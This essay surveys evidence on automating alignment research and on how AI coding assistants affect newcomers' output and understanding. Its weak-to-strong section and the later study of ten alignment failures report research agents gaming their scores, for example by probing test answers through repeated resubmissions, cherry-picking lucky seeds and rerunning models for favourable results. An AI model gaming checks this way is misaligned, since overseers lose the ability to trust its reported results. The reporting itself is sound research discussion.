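Both arguments so far assume that people will keep running the experiments. If agents take over that work entirely, how newcomers learn it matters much less. David Demitri Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) makes the fullest case that this is happening. Africa wrote the essay in March to help a research team decide whom to hire and fund. Its main claim is that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, which leaves alignment research short of precise questions and of people who can tell which questions matter.

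### What makes a task easy to automate

Africa lists five properties that determine how soon AI can take over a research task:

- how cheaply someone can check the output
- how well specified the task is
- how quickly feedback arrives
- how much training data exists for that kind of work
- how many fields the task combines

In the sales-dialogue experiment, fine-tuning the model does well on all five criteria. The researcher can specify exactly what they want and see within minutes whether the loss is falling, and there is plenty of similar code online. Deciding what counts as a lie does badly on most of them. No program can check the definition, a poor one may cause no visible problems for months, and writing a good one probably requires some knowledge of philosophy and psychology.

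These properties tend to go together, so Africa sorts research into four categories. Specified execution means carrying out a written plan, such as training a sparse autoencoder on a given layer with given settings. Africa expected AI to do nearly all of this within 6 to 12 months, or between September 2026 and March 2027.

In open-ended technical work, such as finding out what one of the autoencoder's features represents or designing a new test for sycophancy, the researcher knows the field but has to work out which steps to take. Agents can partly make up for weak intuition by running many cheap experiments. But Africa notes that Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which models argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth, went slowly even though a very strong team had access to automation.

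Formalization turns a vague concern into a question that research can answer. For example, people worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to hide other goals. To study it, someone must define it precisely enough to write a test and be confident that the test measures the right thing. AI can suggest 20 definitions, but Africa thinks a person still has to choose the one that captures the concern. Africa expected AI to make formalization perhaps twice as productive, with no larger change within 18 months.

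Strategic judgment includes deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing and weighing all the evidence on how far to trust a model. Africa suspects AI will automate strategic judgment last.

The evidence is much stronger for the forecast about execution than for those about formalization and strategic judgment. Africa supports the first with several benchmarks and reports from AI companies, but describes the quantitative evidence on formalization as "Thin!" On strategic judgment, Africa relies mostly on the fact that few people claim AI can do it.

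### How the forecasts look in December 2026

Africa started from a METR time horizon of 14.5 hours and forecast about 30, 48 or 96 hours for October 2026, depending on how fast the horizon doubled. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, slightly below the slowest forecast. But METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. METR also found the horizon doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days), faster than the 129 days in Africa's middle forecast.

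Work inside AI companies seems harder to automate than these tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. But a newcomer's first project is usually small and self-contained, so it is probably more like METR's tasks than like work on a company's own systems.

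The forecast about formalization has held up so far. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This may not last long. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Superhuman roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A company might prefer the AI for its speed even if the AI had worse judgment, so Africa could still be right about judgment. But Africa's 18 months end in September 2027, and someone who starts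 a two-year retraining now will finish well after that.

### What it would mean for newcomers

Africa wants organisations to stop hiring and funding people mainly to implement experiments. In Africa's view, they should instead hire people who build tools for agents or are unusually good at getting results from agents, and perhaps people with management experience.

The outlook is better for mathematicians, theorists and senior cognitive scientists, whom Africa expects to become much more productive. In three of the five research agendas Africa reviewed, the researchers explicitly said they hadn't found the right precise questions. One open question is what researchers should mean by a model's "persona". The term could mean a pattern of behaviour the model keeps returning to, a hidden variable that explains its answers, or a cluster in its activations. A cognitive scientist might help choose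 between these without writing any code.

Africa's case for mathematicians also relied on a guess that AI would automate well-specified theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than experiments. AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 has weakened that reason, but mathematicians could still be valuable for framing questions.

This is less encouraging for newcomers than it first sounds. Africa mostly wants senior people with proven judgment, and a psychologist with excellent judgment in their own field may have very little about language models. Africa also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sees a key shortage of smart people who can execute, which doesn't fit well with the advice to stop hiring them.

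### Agents on an open research problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which tested agents on open-ended technical work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model (4 billion weights) using only supervision from a weaker one (half a billion). This is analogous to people supervising AI smarter than themselves.

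They measured success by the performance gap recovered, (s − w)/(c − w), where w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and c is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. The score is 0 if the strong model only matches the weak model, and 1 if it does as well as it would after learning from correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task about which chat replies people prefer, and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days. They proposed the ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and shared their findings, at a total cost of about $18,000. People helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without those starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost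 three times as high as the researchers.

The agents' methods didn't work equally well elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was small enough to be noise.

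The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak teacher.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked, when they were supposed to train a model to judge it.
- Agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and built the next one from it.
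- Agents changed their prediction for one test question at a time and resubmitted, so that a rise or fall in the score revealed the right answer.

Anthropic detected these entries and disqualified them. Limiting the number of submissions barely helped unless the limit was extremely strict. A newcomer who delegates an experiment to agents would also have to notice such tricks, and even the experienced researchers who designed this test didn't anticipate these.

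### Ten alignment failures

In August, Anthropic published a larger study of work closer to everyday alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small public models. Each agent consulted a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Once a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The rules banned benchmark data and copying from a stronger model.

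Each failure had three to five benchmarks, each scored by the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, (new − old)/(1 − old). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each failure.

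| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
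| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
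| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly held up under Petri, an auditing tool in which another model invents conversations to provoke the bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check reliably catches only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. In an appendix, they report that the ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

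For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of 3 points, the top one would score about 8 points too high. The averages also exaggerate the difference. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas 20%, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

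Another result is more worrying for people who hope to contribute ideas. Chen and colleagues gave agents a researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

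Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same model in the hope of a lucky score. These agents didn't try hard to hide the cheating, but later ones might.

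People still chose the failures and checked the benchmarks, partly by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark. A psychologist could do much of that work when the failure is deception, without knowing any machine learning engineering. Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960, plus the GPUs. Anthropic has released the software. A newcomer with a good new benchmark could therefore have agents do most of the remaining work, provided someone can tell when the agents cheat.

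### Work without a score

Anthropic chose the April problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and says most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that many important alignment tasks have no clear criteria for success and that human judgment about them is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a weak, safe model shows about a more powerful one. Researchers can't put the powerful model in a position to do serious harm to see what it does.

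If people train agents on human approval in such cases, the agents learn to produce work that looks right, and the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some may also be errors a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

Errors can also be correlated. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but about 5% if they all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

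The reply is that researchers can score more of this work. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a full evaluation, which agents could then work on. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will let people train agents on vaguer tasks, such as scoping research projects. Wen and colleagues also doubt that agents need good research judgment, because agents that make many cheap attempts may find what a researcher with better judgment would have found.

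This reply is convincing for failures that people can recognise. Someone still has to turn each failure into a good evaluation, and METR's results suggest that agents can't yet do that well. The reply is much less convincing where even experts can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a training target is no better than the evaluation behind it, so agents given a bad target would get better at the wrong thing.

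Their objection is mainly about interpreting experiments, so it gives newcomers little reason to train only for running them. People may not keep the work of interpretation either, because companies could hand it to agents even if doing so is unsafe. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that bears directly on newcomers. Non-experts would work with agents on research problems that experts solved too recently for the solutions to be in the model's training data. The organisers could then measure how often each kind of team reaches the known result.

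## How much do assistants raise what an outsider can do?

No published study compares how long newcomers take to learn alignment research with and without a coding assistant. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would come close. For now, the evidence is a few first-person accounts, usage data from Anthropic, and experiments in neighbouring fields such as data science.

The training programmes ARENA and BlueDot mostly take people who can already code, so even an excellent project by a participant wouldn't show how much the assistant contributed or what someone who had never programmed could have done.

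### What newcomers report

One encouraging account comes from a former iPhone developer who was trying out AI safety work. The engineer added an existing benchmark of moral reasoning to a public collection of evaluations for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. It took three weeks at most, even though the engineer was using Claude Code for the first time and working in Python instead of Swift. A maintainer reviewed and accepted the code. The engineer found the work surprisingly familiar, since it mostly meant writing code to a specification and testing it well. But the engineer also suspected that creating an evaluation was one of the easier tasks in the field.

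A programmer who tried interpretability research fared worse. They tested whether an agent could break a soft prompt (a set of numbers that steers a model in place of written instructions) down into ordinary prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this for about 36 hours, with the programmer present for a couple of them. Most of the work the programmer looked at contained no obvious mistakes, but some scripts matched the agent's research log only loosely, and obvious follow-up experiments were missing. The programmer knew enough to find parts of the code suspicious, but not enough to be confident of catching every error. They ended up with only tentative answers and concluded that they lacked the skills to evaluate the agent's work.

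klaudymeatballs, in *Trying "AI research" as a layperson*, describes a similar attempt at ordinary machine learning. The author is an engineer who doesn't train language models at work. They used Opus 4.6 to fine-tune a model with 0.6 billion weights, hoping it would score 10% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. Some of the mathematics datasets turned out to contain only coding problems, which made the results of experiments hard to explain. There were also out-of-memory errors and other crashes that the engineer discovered only by running the code.

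The engineer's biggest mistake seems to have been in choosing what to try. As klaudymeatballs puts it, models "won't lift you out of a bad search space". The engineer spent a long time comparing datasets by length, format and style of reasoning. They noticed only after reading the fine-tuned models' answers that the reasoning in the training examples looked nothing like the model's own, and that training it on its own kind of reasoning was more promising.

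An experiment can now take very little of a person's time. In one case, someone gave Opus 4.6 a research idea and about two hours of direction and review. Within roughly a day, the agent designed an experiment with four conditions, wrote the code, sent 400 requests to a model and judged the answers.

Three of these four people were already programmers, so their accounts mostly show that a software engineer can now start on machine learning without studying it first. They are much weaker evidence about someone, such as a psychologist, who has never programmed. They also suggest that the main difficulty has shifted, since none of the three was stuck for long on getting code to run, but two had trouble knowing whether the agent was doing the right thing.

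Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation accomplished what they set out to do nearly as often as software engineers. They typically decided what to do and left most decisions about how to do it to Claude. People with more expertise in the task's domain got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often.

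This is good news for newcomers, but it doesn't mean they would match engineers on the same task. People choose their own tasks, and engineers probably choose harder ones. A session that looks successful can also contain a silent bug. It's also unclear which expertise matters in the sales-dialogue experiment, where a psychologist knows a great deal about deception but perhaps nothing about fine-tuning. To separate the effect of the assistant from the choice of task, researchers have to give people the same tasks and randomly assign who gets the assistant.

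### The BCG trial

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports the closest experiment of this kind. In March and April 2024, the experiment tested whether management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) could do data science with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. More than 60% of the participants had never coded or knew only the basics.

The researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants to two equal groups, balancing them for coding skill, degree, role and several other characteristics. One group could use ChatGPT and got 15 to 20 minutes of training in prompting it for technical problems. The other got equally long training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow. Each consultant was then randomly given two of three tasks and had 90 minutes for each.

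The coding task was to clean and combine two datasets in Python and find the five customers with the highest average cost. In the statistics task, consultants had to interpret plots, calculate probabilities and find the errors in an AI's plan for predicting who would take out a mortgage. In the prediction task, they got historical football results and had to choose their own method for modeling how predictable each match was. BCG's data scientists had designed all three tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own.

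Another 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI, and their average set the benchmark.

| Task | Points below benchmark without ChatGPT | Points below benchmark with ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 18 |

The gain on prediction differs from the gap between the two scores because of rounding. In total, 487 people finished both of their tasks. The coding task was submitted by 167 people with ChatGPT and 133 without it, but the main results held in a statistical check for uneven dropout.

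On coding, Wiles and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the scores of the consultants with ChatGPT and those of the data scientists. But the score gave partial credit for each of ten steps. Only five people with ChatGPT got everything right, and nobody did without it. Partial credit is a reasonable way to measure skill, but it is too generous as a measure of whether someone could run an experiment, because a program that does nine steps correctly but doesn't remove duplicate records can still return the wrong five customers.

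The consultants with the least coding experience gained the most on the coding and statistics tasks. But experience probably had little effect on the size of the coding gain, because already competent coders improved by 51 points, slightly more than the average. These coders finished only 5 points below the data scientists on both tasks.

On the prediction task, by contrast, competent coders without ChatGPT did no better than people who had never coded. With it, they gained 27 points, compared with an average gain of 18, but were still 20 points short of the benchmark. One plausible explanation is that ChatGPT could supply the code, but people needed some experience to judge which of its suggested methods made sense. This task was the most like research because nobody had told the consultants which steps to take.

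Afterwards, without AI, both groups answered five questions about probability, machine learning and Python, and the ChatGPT group did about as well as the Stack Overflow group. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. The result shows that people can produce technical work without learning from it. But participants had worked for only a few hours, under time pressure, so the test doesn't show what would happen over several months.

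ChatGPT users also overestimated the tool. For four problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve, they put its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the other group did. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, warns that employees may not know enough to notice when the tool is wrong, but it calls the trial "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether AI can help people do work beyond their current skills. That is fair for the coding result but too strong for the prediction result, and Wiles and colleagues themselves conclude that the consultants' work isn't interchangeable with that of data scientists.

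The size of these gains is now mostly out of date. GPT-4 worked in a chat window, and the trial's task designers chose problems with GPT-4's weaknesses in mind. A current agent could probably do the whole coding task alone. But the trial included no deep learning (training neural networks with many layers, which includes all language models) and no project that a person had to carry from start to finish. Alignment experiments usually involve both. The difference between the tasks may hold up better than the size of the gains, because agents are still much stronger on well-specified work than on work where someone has to choose the approach.

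How much an assistant helps may also depend on how close the outsider's own field is to the new one. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at a large UK firm in which people from other occupations did specialists' work, planning and then writing web articles. In Fortune (2026), the researchers report that AI effectively closed the gap in planning, but that beyond some point, which they call a wall, it can't make up for missing expertise. Writing articles is very different from training models, so this is weak evidence about alignment research. Still, a physicist who already fits models to data might well get further with an agent than a lawyer would.

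### Chemistry students who retrained a neural network

A small project in Rotterdam covered deep learning, which the BCG trial left out. Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues (2026), in *PRAISE*, describe a workflow that helps scientists who can't program run published AI models on their own data. Three third-year chemistry students and their tutor, a chemist, tried it with AI coding assistants. None of the four had a background in programming or data science.

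They worked with ProSmith, a model that predicts whether an enzyme will act on a given molecule. Within four months they had reproduced the published model, retrained it on additional data and written a script for making new predictions. They had to go back to an earlier step four times:

- Retraining on Windows kept failing, with errors nobody could trace. The group moved to Linux on a national research cloud, where the errors disappeared.
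- The training data didn't include the enzymes and molecules they cared about, so they added pairs from online databases and traced each one to its original publication.
- Many of the pairs labelled as non-reactions were random combinations that nobody had tested. The group tried another dataset with negative results from real experiments.
- A checklist led them to suspect that the program was using validation data improperly. They reported this to ProSmith's developer and inspected the code, which turned out not to have a leak, but they reorganised the training anyway.

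Two of these problems were about chemical data, where the students' own training was useful.

The table shows the test results. Precision is the share of predicted reactions that were real. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) accounts for every kind of right and wrong prediction and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 no better than chance. It is useful here because a model can get high accuracy just by predicting the more common answer.

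| Version of ProSmith | Accuracy | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, on Windows | 0.93 | not calculated | 0.80 |
| Original, on Linux | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| With pairs from the literature | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| With tested negatives | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| With reorganised training | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The group trained each version only once. Identical training runs can differ by almost three percentage points in accuracy, so the table doesn't show which changes helped. Achterweust and colleagues think the last version scored lower partly because it had less training data.

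The table shows that people without programming experience got a real deep learning model to work, and that it kept working after they changed it. That would have been very hard for them a few years earlier. It is unclear how much the assistants helped, because there was no comparison group. The students also had a written workflow and a tutor, and their institution chose the model and the computers. Achterweust and colleagues say that users still need basic computer skills, such as installing programs and understanding documentation.

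The project began in 2024, so current agents might have shortened the four months considerably. They would probably have recognised the trouble with Windows much sooner. It is less clear whether they would have noticed that the negatives were made up.

Someone reproducing a published model, unlike someone doing new research, also knows roughly what result to expect. If the students had got an MCC of 0.3, they would have known that something was wrong, but the sales-dialogue experiment has no published result to compare against. A newcomer could catch some mistakes this way by first reproducing a published experiment on deception and then replacing only the training dialogues. This is close to Nanda's advice to begin by extending someone else's paper.

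### Why experienced developers got slower

The results so far suggest that assistants help, though not always as much as people hope. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known trial in which AI made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower.

The developers worked on large public software projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR's researchers decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. After adjusting for task difficulty, tasks took 19% longer on average when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

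Before they started, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. By then it was harder to find people willing to work without AI. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for 47 new developers. Both intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

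METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers stayed out of the trial because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, so the trial missed some of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. It was also hard to record the time spent on a task when a developer did something else while an agent worked.

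There are good reasons to doubt that the early slowdown would apply to newcomers. The developers knew their projects thoroughly, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Their projects averaged over a million lines of code, with strict standards and many unwritten conventions that the AI didn't follow. A first alignment experiment may need only a few hundred lines of new code. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. Without AI, a newcomer may also have to spend weeks learning to write code that an expert already knows how to write.

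The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more likely to carry over to newcomers. The developers had done similar tasks by hand for years and still misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points. A newcomer who has never fine-tuned a model without an assistant has nothing to compare with, so their estimate that an agent saved them a month is mostly a guess.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. AI makes some tasks so easy that people do them even when they matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Even the lower estimates may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was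 confident that both had overstated the increase.

### How checking uses up the time saved

Suppose a project takes 30 hours, the length of BlueDot Impact's research sprint, and 20 of those hours are coding. An assistant makes the coding five times faster, so it takes 4 hours. The other 10 hours stay the same, and the researcher spends 5 extra hours checking the assistant's code. The project now takes 10 + 4 + 5 = 19 hours, 37% less than before, even though coding time fell by 80%.

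If coding by hand takes C hours, an assistant makes it k times faster, and checking the code adds V hours, the assistant saves C(1 − 1/k) − V hours. In this project, where C is 20 and k is 5, that comes to 16 − V. With 10 hours of checking, the researcher saves 6 hours. With 16, they save nothing, and with 20, they would finish sooner by writing the code themselves. An assistant that wrote the code instantly would save only 4 more hours than this one, the same as cutting the checking from 5 hours to 1.

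The fivefold speedup is an assumption, though a reasonable one. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January and estimated that Claude Code made the tasks they used it for between 1.5 and 13 times faster. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. Including 5 hours of checking, the 30-hour project would take about 28 hours at the bottom of that range and 17 at the top.

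Many newcomers can't simply spend 20 hours coding by hand instead, because they would first have to learn how. Nanda allows up to 200 hours for the basics. If skipping them made checking take 10 hours longer on every project, the newcomer would still be ahead on time until their twentieth project, which is a strong argument for starting with an assistant.

But this assumes that they could check the code if they had enough time. The programmer who tried interpretability research used an agent that needed only a couple of hours of attention, but couldn't tell which of its results to believe. Spending more time on the same scripts might not have helped much unless the programmer also learned more about the subject.

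## Do newcomers understand what the model has written?

The programmer who tried interpretability research had working scripts but couldn't judge the results. Several experiments published in 2026 help show how common that is. In each, researchers gave some people an AI assistant, gave others a restricted one or none, and then tested what everyone knew.

The studies measure three different things. Finishing a task means that the program runs and does what the task requires. Understanding the code means being able to say what each part does and what would happen if it changed. Gaining a lasting skill means being able to solve a similar problem months later without the assistant. For example, a psychologist could finish the sales-dialogue experiment without knowing how the program counts lies, or could understand the program at the time but be unable to build another one months later without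 the assistant.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 developers. All of them used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Learning Trio is fairly close to what alignment researchers need, because a program that sends thousands of requests to a model at once uses the same kind of programming. Anthropic describes the developers as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

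Each developer had 35 minutes to write two short programs. One had to print a message every second while other functions ran, and the other had to fetch records and handle missing ones. Everyone could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer marks, though people often quote it as "17% lower". The gap was 0.74 times the standard deviation of the scores (d = 0.74). If scores follow a normal curve, the average developer with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it.

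The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But everyone with AI completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, so they can say that access to it caused the lower scores. They think the scores differed because people learned by fixing their own errors. Developers without AI typically ran into three errors and those with AI into one, and the gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging. This explanation is plausible but less certain, because they hadn't planned the breakdown by question type in advance and didn't randomise how many errors people met.

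Someone new to Python would probably save more time than these developers did. In a 20-person pilot, participants without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, and only 60% finished, compared with 90% of those with AI. The AI group was also significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints to the main trial because they wanted to measure how well people learned Trio. The pilot's quiz gap was even larger (d = 1.7), though an estimate from 20 people is very rough.

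### Ways of using AI that go with better scores

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings of the developers who had AI and sorted them by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
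| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

Weighted by group size, the twelve people in the top three rows averaged 33% and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 69%, which is about the average for developers without AI. So people who used AI to understand the library seem to have learned about as much as people who had no AI, and most of them took only a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

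These results are descriptive, because the developers chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already half understood the subject may have been more likely to ask about concepts, and would have done better on the quiz anyway. The groups are also tiny. The two people with the highest score had the model write the code and then asked it questions. This is roughly what Dower recommends to BlueDot's participants, but two people aren't enough to show that it works.

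Retyping the model's code didn't seem to help, since people who typed it by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it. Nanda's advice against copying and pasting while learning therefore probably works only if people also think about what they are typing.

Better evidence that the kind of help matters comes from school mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues randomly gave about a thousand pupils one of two AI tutors or none. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised pupils' scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. Because pupils didn't choose their tutor, the difference between the two tutors' results can't be due to better pupils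 choosing hints.

Using AI can also improve how people later perform without it. In a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes, which Fan also describes, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. As with Shen and Tamkin's patterns, participants chose how to use the assistant.

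### Understanding your own code

The Trio quiz tested whether people understood a library, whereas *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they understood the code they had just submitted. In the study, 54 computer science students built a website for a variant of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board. Each player placed two symbols per turn and had to fill a whole row or column to win.

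The students had 50 minutes. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program or adapt the snippets themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Giving the second group a restricted chatbot made cheating less of a problem, because study participants who are told not to use AI often do anyway, as 35% did in one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots. But the study therefore compares two kinds of AI help and doesn't show what happens without any.

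Students with the agent built more accurate websites and finished sooner. Everyone then answered twelve questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

| Question | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
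| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The agent group did significantly worse on the first three kinds of question. When picking out their own code from two snippets, they did only a little better than chance. Across all four kinds, they averaged about 67%, compared with 84% for the chatbot group. A language model wrote the questions to fit each student's code, so they could have been easier for one group, but Balepur and colleagues compared samples from both and found no important differences.

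Before the task, every student took a short quiz on web programming. In the chatbot group, students who did well on the quiz also built better websites. In the agent group, novices (here meaning only computer science students with low quiz scores) submitted code as accurate as the experts' code but understood it less. A mentor who sees a newcomer's experiment running therefore learns much less than before about whether the newcomer understands it, and has to ask to find out.

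The students then had 20 minutes to extend their websites with coloured symbols, a reset button and a rule that a player wins by taking all four corners. This time everyone had only the restricted chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, even though the agent group understood much less of their code. Balepur and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. They estimate that starting from better code raised the agent group's score by about 18 percentage points, while understanding the code less lowered it by about 20. These estimates depend on a statistical model, because students' understanding of their code was not randomly assigned.

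If this is right, a newcomer who starts from an agent's working experiment can probably make small changes to it about as well as someone who wrote a worse version themselves. They would do better if they understood what they were changing.

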